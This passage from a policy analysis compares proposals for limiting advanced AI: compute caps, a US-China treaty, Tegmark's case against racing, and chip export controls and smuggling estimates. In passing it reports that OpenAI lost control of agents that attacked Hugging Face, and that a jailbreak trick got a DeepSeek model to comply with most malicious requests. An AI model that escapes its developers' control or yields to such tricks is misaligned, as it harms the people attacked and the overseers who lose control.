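These limits are far stricter than any in the allies-first plans. Belfield's starting threshold is a hundred times higher, and a company that crossed it would come under scrutiny, whereas this agreement would make a training run that large illegal. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been over the limit. People could still use existing models.

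The drafters set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and the amount keeps falling. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

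For this reason the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, which none of the allies-first plans does. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to follow their work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This may be the hardest part of the draft to win support for in either country, because it requires governments to monitor what scientists are working on, which counting chips does not.

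Members' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first look for chips already in use, by searching supply-chain records, company reports and data on electricity consumption, and by carrying out inspections. Members would track new chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Smaller groups of chips are a tolerable risk for now, because even 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level.

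Some other proposals would monitor only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon vastly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden stock of 1,000 H100s is a tiny fraction of the world's supply, yet it could break the ban within about a month. Leaks must therefore be smaller here than in Amodei's plan, where a leaky ban can still protect a lead. But Chinese agencies would help find the missing chips.

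Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would apply mainly to states outside the agreement. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then try other ways of disrupting the project.

The drafters admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also say neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

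Giving up the American lead may make the offer acceptable to Beijing, if Salib is right that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently second. But a freeze would leave American companies with most of the world's AI chips and the best existing models. Beijing might think the treaty would keep China second for as long as the freeze lasted, which could be decades.

### Aguirre's caps on computing power

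In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also calls for hard limits on computing power, but would start with domestic rules. His target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks a system with one or two of these properties can remain a tool, but that people could not control a system with all three once it exceeded human ability.

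Aguirre would first require developers to measure and report the computing power they use. Governments would then cap how much can be used to train a model and to run one. The cap on running models is meant to stop an AI from thinking and acting too fast for people to supervise. Scher and colleagues leave that cap out of their draft because controlling how people run models would be more invasive, and they hope to stop dangerous models from being trained. If one had already been trained, their ban would have come too late, but a cap on running it would still be of some use.

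The law would set the caps, and security features built into AI chips would help enforce them, much as a phone's hardware can block unauthorised software. Only a few companies make these chips, so governments could enforce the rules through the supply chain. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also face strict liability, paying for any harm even if they had been careful.

Most of this could begin in one country. Aguirre says that oversight and liability can start immediately, while long-term containment requires international agreements like those that control nuclear weapons. His order of events is therefore closer to O'Keefe's than to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's.

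Aguirre and Amodei disagree about how much democracies would gain from a lead in AI. Amodei wants them to stay ahead because he fears what authoritarian states would do with powerful AI. Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from whoever built it, so democracies would gain little by building it first. If he is right, an American government has much less to lose by bringing China into an agreement early.

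### Tegmark's argument against a race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, developed this point in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was responding to Amodei's earlier plan for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark's argument against the plan has four premises.

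1. **China would race too.** If the democracies try to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to save time.

2. **AGI will probably come before anyone can control it.** Tegmark notes that forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to a few years, while research on control had made much less progress. Most of that research trained language models not to say harmful things, which is different from making sure that they do not have harmful goals. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this premise some support, since OpenAI lost control of agents well short of superintelligence.

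3. **Losing control would hurt the winner as much as the loser.** In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off. Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes.

4. **Giving up AGI costs little for now.** He thinks AI tools that people can control would deliver almost everything that people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads.

Of these premises, a defence ministry would be most likely to reject the fourth. A general who expects AGI to bring lasting military superiority will not think that better medical software makes up for giving that up. Tegmark would answer that nobody can use a weapon they don't control, so the fourth premise depends heavily on the second. If the chance of losing control were 5%, some governments would accept that risk to gain lasting military superiority.

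He was arguing against a coalition that races. Amodei's 2026 plan keeps the chip controls but replaces the race with a slowdown, so the case against racing no longer applies to it directly. But the first premise still matters, because China might respond to chip controls by racing even if the democracies were slowing down.

Tegmark also wants national safety standards to come before any treaty. Each country would adopt them in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. An AGI developer would have to show in numbers that the risk was low enough, as a nuclear reactor's builder does for a meltdown. AGI would stay off the market until someone could meet that standard, which would also cover development for systems that might escape control. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would have a shared interest in harmonising them and pressing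 the rest of the world to follow.

### If cooperation fails

Suppose the United States adopts such standards and China's leaders, unconvinced of the danger, keep going. American restraint would not prevent the catastrophe, because China would build the uncontrollable system instead. Washington would have to either race after all or hope that Beijing changed its mind. Tegmark's premises show that both countries are better off if both stop, but not that either is better off stopping alone.

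The reply is that each government will act without the other's promise once it understands the risk, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the White House wants to be overthrown by a machine that one of its own companies built. This is plausible, but it requires both governments to become convinced at roughly the same time. Each would also want to know that the other had stopped, which is harder to confirm for a training run than for a missile.

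A more cautious version would try cooperation first and keep chip controls in reserve. But those controls would take years to build, and any chipmaking tools that China bought during failed talks would weaken them. If Washington starts preparing the controls early, Beijing may take this as evidence that the United States never meant to cooperate.

Scher and colleagues' plan has export controls and sanctions as a fallback against smaller states. It has much less to fall back on against China, because it relies on China to help enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

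### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Events since September 2026 give some evidence of how willing Beijing is to reach an agreement. Ten days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to hold their second meeting of the year, in Washington on 24 September, both governments dismissed calls for an AI slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

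The two governments still held their first dialogue on AI that month, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. A few days later, Guo said China was ready to keep talking through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

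On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers came to use similar methods, a later agreement could build on them, but exchanging methods would not commit either side to act on a bad test result.

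Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). In China's more general account, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

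UDN reported that the second round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place or whether the incident channel is working. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the agenda include what developers must do before they release a system.

All this shows that Beijing will discuss AI risks with Washington at a high level, even while the two quarrel over chips, but not that it would limit its own developers. China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an incident channel, which could be useful even to a government that intends to race. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, thinks China's aim at the three summits was to keep talking and drag things out. According to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala,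 2026), Chinese AI experts support safety measures and global cooperation but have rejected the two companies' calls to slow down.

Beijing has not clearly refused a mutual limit either, because Washington does not appear to have offered one. Trump told Fox News after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*), but he rejected anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. That would surely rule out a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. At present, neither government is a willing partner for the China-first plans.

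### Whether chip controls buy bargaining power or spend trust

Both camps believe that AI could escape human control and that the concentrated chip supply gives governments a way to prevent it. Both would deny chips to a state that refused the rules, but they disagree about whether to deny them to China before it has had a chance to accept those rules.

Supporters of early denial expect a weaker China to make a better offer, and the November summit gives them some evidence. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still broke with decades of protocol to greet Trump at the airport. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains the welcome as an attempt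 to stop a spiral of export controls. If she is right, the controls hurt enough to make Beijing want something from Washington.

Supporters of an agreement with China first can cite events from the same week. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could also apply pressure through critical minerals such as gallium and germanium, because its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States was due to expire later that month. A few days before the new rule, an editorial in China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory to urge cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, went further, arguing that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one share the goal of containing China. State media have their own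 reasons to publish such views. But if Chinese officials share them, they will treat American warnings about dangerous AI as a bargaining tactic, and the China-first plans depend on those officials believing the warnings.

Both effects are probably real, and the November controls do not show which is larger. Washington does not seem to have offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

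The China-first camp could ask Washington to commit publicly to easing its existing controls once China accepts the same limits as the United States and lets inspectors verify its compliance. The controls could stay in place when talks begin. Amodei's plan rules out that commitment for as long as he wants to keep chips from China. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the United States would give up much less by making the commitment, because both countries' chips would be under inspection and neither country could use them to train a more powerful model.

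## The case for winning the race, by withholding chips or by selling them

Under both the allies-first and China-first plans, the United States would limit its own AI developers. Two other groups would let those developers go as fast as they can. One would keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China to widen the American lead. The other would sell chips to China to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and to help pay for American research.

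### Withholding chips to lengthen the lead

*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, written around October 2025 by the conservative think tank American Compass, proposes the simplest version. The United States would stop all sales of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China, including immersion DUV machines. Chinese companies could not rent the chips abroad either. American Compass would prefer allies to impose the tool controls themselves, and the United States would offer them cooperation on critical minerals in return. If they refused, it would use the foreign direct product rule against their companies. The plan needs allies to withhold tools, but it doesn't call for any country to restrain its own AI developers.

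Supporters focus on chips because they are one of the few things China lacks. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China also trains far more scientists and engineers and has a manufacturing base more than twice as large. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many.

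Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains how a lead in chips could grow into a lasting lead in AI. Chinese developers might try to make up for scarce chips with better methods, but finding those also takes computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. As AI models take over more of the research, the advantage compounds. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

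Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the frontier partly by getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Washington stopped both, Anthropic thinks democracies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the paper's other scenario, Washington stops neither, Chinese models stay close behind, and Beijing gains the advantage by putting them to use faster and exporting them cheaply.

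Both papers expect the leading country to gain military power. Anthropic uses the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic also fears that powerful AI could remove that need.

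Anthropic also gives a safety argument for a long lead. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers also seem to take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If those differences persist, the world is safer with American companies ahead, even if they do not slow down.

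Anthropic's leadership still wants chip controls but now also wants a slowdown. In January 2026, Amodei told an audience at Davos that companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, Observer reported. The May paper said a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it proposed no slowdown. By September, Amodei was calling for one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training. The lead Anthropic hoped for in May is about as long as the extra year or two Amodei now wants for safety research.

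### What a lead does for safety if nobody uses it

Suppose American companies would build a dangerous system in January 2028 if they kept going at full speed. They would build it then whether their lead over China was three months or 18. The longer lead would delay the Chinese version, which matters a great deal if the main fear is Chinese misuse. But it would not help prevent an American system from escaping its developers' control unless the developers used the lead to wait.

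A longer lead over China might still reduce the pressure to cut corners. But American companies also compete with one another, and export controls do not change that. American companies were already ahead of China when OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to what Amodei was then saying alongside them. He thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely, and he criticises Amodei for committing himself to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. (He was responding to an essay that Amodei wrote before he called for a slowdown.)

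A long lead does keep open the option of slowing down later, which is a good reason for someone unsure how dangerous AI will become to support the controls. But that option is useful only if the government has a way to slow its companies down, and American Compass doesn't propose one.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also wants the United States to stay ahead. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from spring 2025, argues that banning chip sales to China works against that goal.

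A company has to spend heavily on designing a new chip before it sells any. The more chips it sells, the less of that cost each one has to cover, and the more money is left for designing the next generation. If Nvidia leaves China, its customers there buy from Huawei, which can use their money to improve its chips. Huawei might then take customers from Nvidia in Brazil or Indonesia. ITIF therefore expects each chip Nvidia sells in China to help Nvidia and hold back Huawei.

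Software adds to the dependence, because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own tools, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in July 2025 that every civil AI model "should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning American chips and their software (RCR Wireless, *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China*, 2025). In a 2026 interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called the restrictions a mistake and said Nvidia should serve the Chinese market "for as long as we can". He also said that anyone who cares about AI safety has to open a dialogue with China.

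A later ITIF paper, *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, would still ban sales to organisations that support the Chinese military. Other Chinese companies would have to wait 6 or 12 months before ordering a newly released chip, so that American companies could buy it first. The delay would be a mild handicap. If chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, a year-old chip is about 70% as fast as a new one, and a buyer could make up the difference with about 1.4 times as many chips.

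ITIF also supports allied controls on the most advanced chipmaking tools, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". A single lithography machine can help produce chips for years. The two groups therefore agree on EUV machines and disagree mainly about finished chips.

### The Trump administration's reasons for licensing sales

The Trump administration has moved between withholding chips from China and allowing their sale. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China under earlier export rules. It reversed the ban in July, and in August it began issuing licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

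In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department then replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* lists the conditions. American buyers must have an adequate supply, an outside party must review the chips before export, and the Chinese military may not use them. China may buy at most half as many chips as American customers do. The administration kept Nvidia's newer chips off limits, so the chips China could buy were about 18 months behind the best.

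Officials have not given one consistent reason for this. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. That same month, Bessent called the controls on Nvidia a "negotiating chip", which implies that Washington might trade them away. ITIF complained that it could not tell whether the policy was meant to win concessions from China, raise revenue or protect American leadership.

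By November 2026 Bessent was defending a compromise. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*, he said Washington did not yet need further limits on Nvidia's older chips because it had just restricted remote access to advanced ones. Selling China older chips while keeping the newest at home resembles ITIF's waiting period, but is longer.

### Whether Chinese customers pay for American research

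ITIF gives no figures for how much sales to China contribute to research. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026. Without them, Nvidia would still have taken in close to $90 billion that quarter, so it seems unlikely that it would have had to cancel any research projects.

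Chinese customers would spend more on American chips if Washington let them buy freely. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips there in six months, about four times as many as the government approved. But those orders would raise Nvidia's total revenue only if it had spare chips to fill them. In August 2025 Huang told investors that "everything's sold out", and American Compass concludes that some sales to China come at the expense of American buyers. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere, so losing Chinese sales barely changes its research budget. Those sales would matter much more if demand elsewhere fell.

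Toolmakers have more at stake, since China accounted for a third of ASML's system sales in 2025. ITIF accepts that controls impose real costs on them and suggests making up for lost sales by expanding markets in friendly countries, which Nvidia could also do.

Nvidia has already shown that it can do without some of this revenue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that in November 2026 the company said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Huang had resigned days before the announcement amid a scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). It is unclear whether the shipments will resume.

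### Whether dependence would hold China back

American Compass argues that the "addiction thesis", its name for the belief that China will stay dependent on American products, has failed before. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Western companies entered China hoping to dominate a huge market. Chinese companies learned from them, received subsidies and then displaced them. The United States pioneered much of the technology in solar panels, but China had over 80% of the world market by 2021.

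This history is a better argument against selling chipmaking tools than against selling finished chips, because a company that buys an Nvidia chip does not learn how to manufacture one. American Compass's more direct argument against selling chips is that they give Chinese laboratories computing power now, while Chinese industry learns to make its own. Software would not keep those laboratories using American chips for long either. American cloud companies already design their own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia, and Beijing has at least as much reason to do so.

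Beijing can also limit its companies' dependence on American chips by controlling what they buy. When Washington opened H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese officials had reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. They were also considering making companies buy a certain share of Chinese chips, according to Deccan Chronicle. China could therefore import enough American chips to relieve its worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

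ITIF concedes that the United States cannot keep China dependent on American chips forever, and hopes only to slow the shift away from them. It thinks controls have sped up China's efforts to replace American chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing's major investments in its chip industry began years before the controls.

The two groups also disagree about how sales to China would affect competition elsewhere. Both want other countries to use American AI, but Anthropic warns that China can export more of its own chips if American ones meet Chinese demand. For example, if Alibaba fills its Chinese data centres with Nvidia chips, Huawei might have more chips left to sell in Malaysia. ITIF expects the loss of Alibaba's orders to weaken Huawei. Anthropic is more likely to be right while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, but ITIF's view becomes more likely once Huawei has to look for buyers.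 American Compass, citing SemiAnalysis, says shortages of high-bandwidth memory and low manufacturing yields were holding back Huawei's production in 2025, which favours Anthropic's view for now.

### The shared claim that slowing down costs too much

The table sets out the main claims behind each view. The first is the one they share.

| Claim | Withhold chips | Sell chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Slowing down would gain less safety than it lost in power** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
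| Controls make China replace American chips sooner | No, Beijing would do it anyway | Yes |
| American chip companies need Chinese revenue to stay ahead | No | Yes |
| Without American chips, China would fall well behind in AI | Yes | Not for long |

American Compass and ITIF take the shared claim for granted, and neither considers the benefits of a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump made the same claim when he rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The main reason for the claim is the one Amodei gave at Davos, that rivals are close behind.

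That reason not to slow down weakens as the lead grows. If controls gave American companies the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for, they could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. If the extra computing power from chip sales helps China catch up, slowing down becomes riskier, so the case for selling chips fits more easily with a refusal to slow down than the case for withholding them does.

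Slowing down may also set the United States back less than both groups assume, even with today's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would probably keep its lead because Chinese companies rely so heavily on following American ones.

The safety gained by slowing down depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible has little reason to give up any of the lead, however long it is. But a six-month delay might seem well worthwhile to someone who puts the chance at 10%, if safety researchers could use the time to reduce the risk.

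## How many restricted chips reach China

The more computing power gets past export controls, the less they can lengthen the American lead. Chinese companies obtain this computing power by smuggling chips, buying chips that the US government licenses, and renting chips in other countries. Huawei has also built AI chips from foreign-made memory and dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits.

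To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert each one into H100-equivalents. They divide its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as a little over two H100s. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model.

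### Smuggled chips

The trade in restricted chips began small but grew quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) expected only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, to enter China that year. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 described eight smuggling networks whose members had talked to journalists in mid-2024. Each network had evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

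CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Part of the evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips, and single-card listings about 400. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and a broker hoping to attract a large buyer may well advertise chips he hasn't found yet.

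Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the newest estimate: smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume a dealer typically handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a median of about 700,000.

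Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If they have found 100,000 chips that were actually smuggled, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but they provide limited support because the estimates are not fully independent. A ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 started from CNAS's figures, and Epoch AI borrowed many of CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

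The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several employees, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors believe most of the rest went there too. The full $2.5 billion would be about 141,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion.

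The other American cases are much smaller. One involves ALX Solutions and about 1,600 H100s. Another, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal that covers 1,776 chips. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price in a larger case that Epoch AI lists, the chips in each of these two cases would be worth about $40 million to $45 million. Another case involves 400 A100s.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for most of the remaining public allegations. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, and that the company denies wrongdoing. The allegations against Supermicro and Megaspeed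 make up almost nine tenths of the public total, and no court has ruled on either case.

Customs records give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer can openly declare what the exporter concealed.

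Chinese AI models may also contain evidence of training on restricted chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download). The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, the banned generation that includes the B200. But the patterns don't show whether the chips were in China, and the developers may have rented them abroad.

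### Licensed sales, and Beijing's limits on them

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, because an H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's computing speed. This figure considerably understates the H20s' usefulness for running trained models, because their memory is faster than the H100's.

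When Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, Beijing began to discourage purchases. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 more H20s when Beijing told companies to stop buying them because of security concerns. Nvidia stopped producing the chip, and Beijing had in effect turned away another 100,000 H100-equivalents.

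The H200, which Trump agreed to license in December 2025, is a much better chip. It matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. McGuire opposed the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calling the H200 the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China. The licence terms required Nvidia to bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States for testing, and the government collected its 25% there as an import tariff. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips on the way, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none.

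In July a US official still described H200 exports as minimal. That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and it wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each.

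According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 chips. CNA's sources also say that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong while Beijing withholds approval for large imports. Those chips would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so either the count is too high or Nvidia has not yet recorded most of them as sales. If the count is right, Beijing could add nearly as much computing power by letting them across the border as Epoch AI thinks smugglers have brought in.

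Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s. Trump suggested to Fox News that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when those chips are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. The main American threshold for AI chips is a little under a third of the H100's performance score. If the cards fall just below it, the order could provide as much computing power as 900,000 H100s, though many small cards are a poor substitute for fewer large chips in a big training run.

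### Chips rented in other countries

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use remotely. These rentals grew out of an ambiguity in American law. From October 2023 the rules barred exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that planned to rent its chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

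The Commerce Department could have closed the gap earlier. It announced in 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered cloud access, but did not do so until November 2026. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use in the meantime.

The estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are much weaker than those for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent. That is an upper bound, far above what Chinese customers could plausibly have rented. A lower bound comes from Megaspeed, which rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found were of the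 same types as the missing ones, they come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as all the H20s.

A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives a rough idea of the level in between. Jefferies expects the new American restrictions on remote access to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's total revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. At that rate, the loss would be around a tenth of its annual sales. If Chinese customers also had a tenth of the world's rentable chips at the end of 2025, they were using about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

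The same forecast suggests how fast the rental business was growing. Supermicro's and Megaspeed's chips cost about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the lost sales would equal between 2.8 and 3.9 million H100-equivalents in one year, more than all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Some of those chips would have served customers with no link to China, because the new restrictions also slow exports to Southeast Asia in general. But Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

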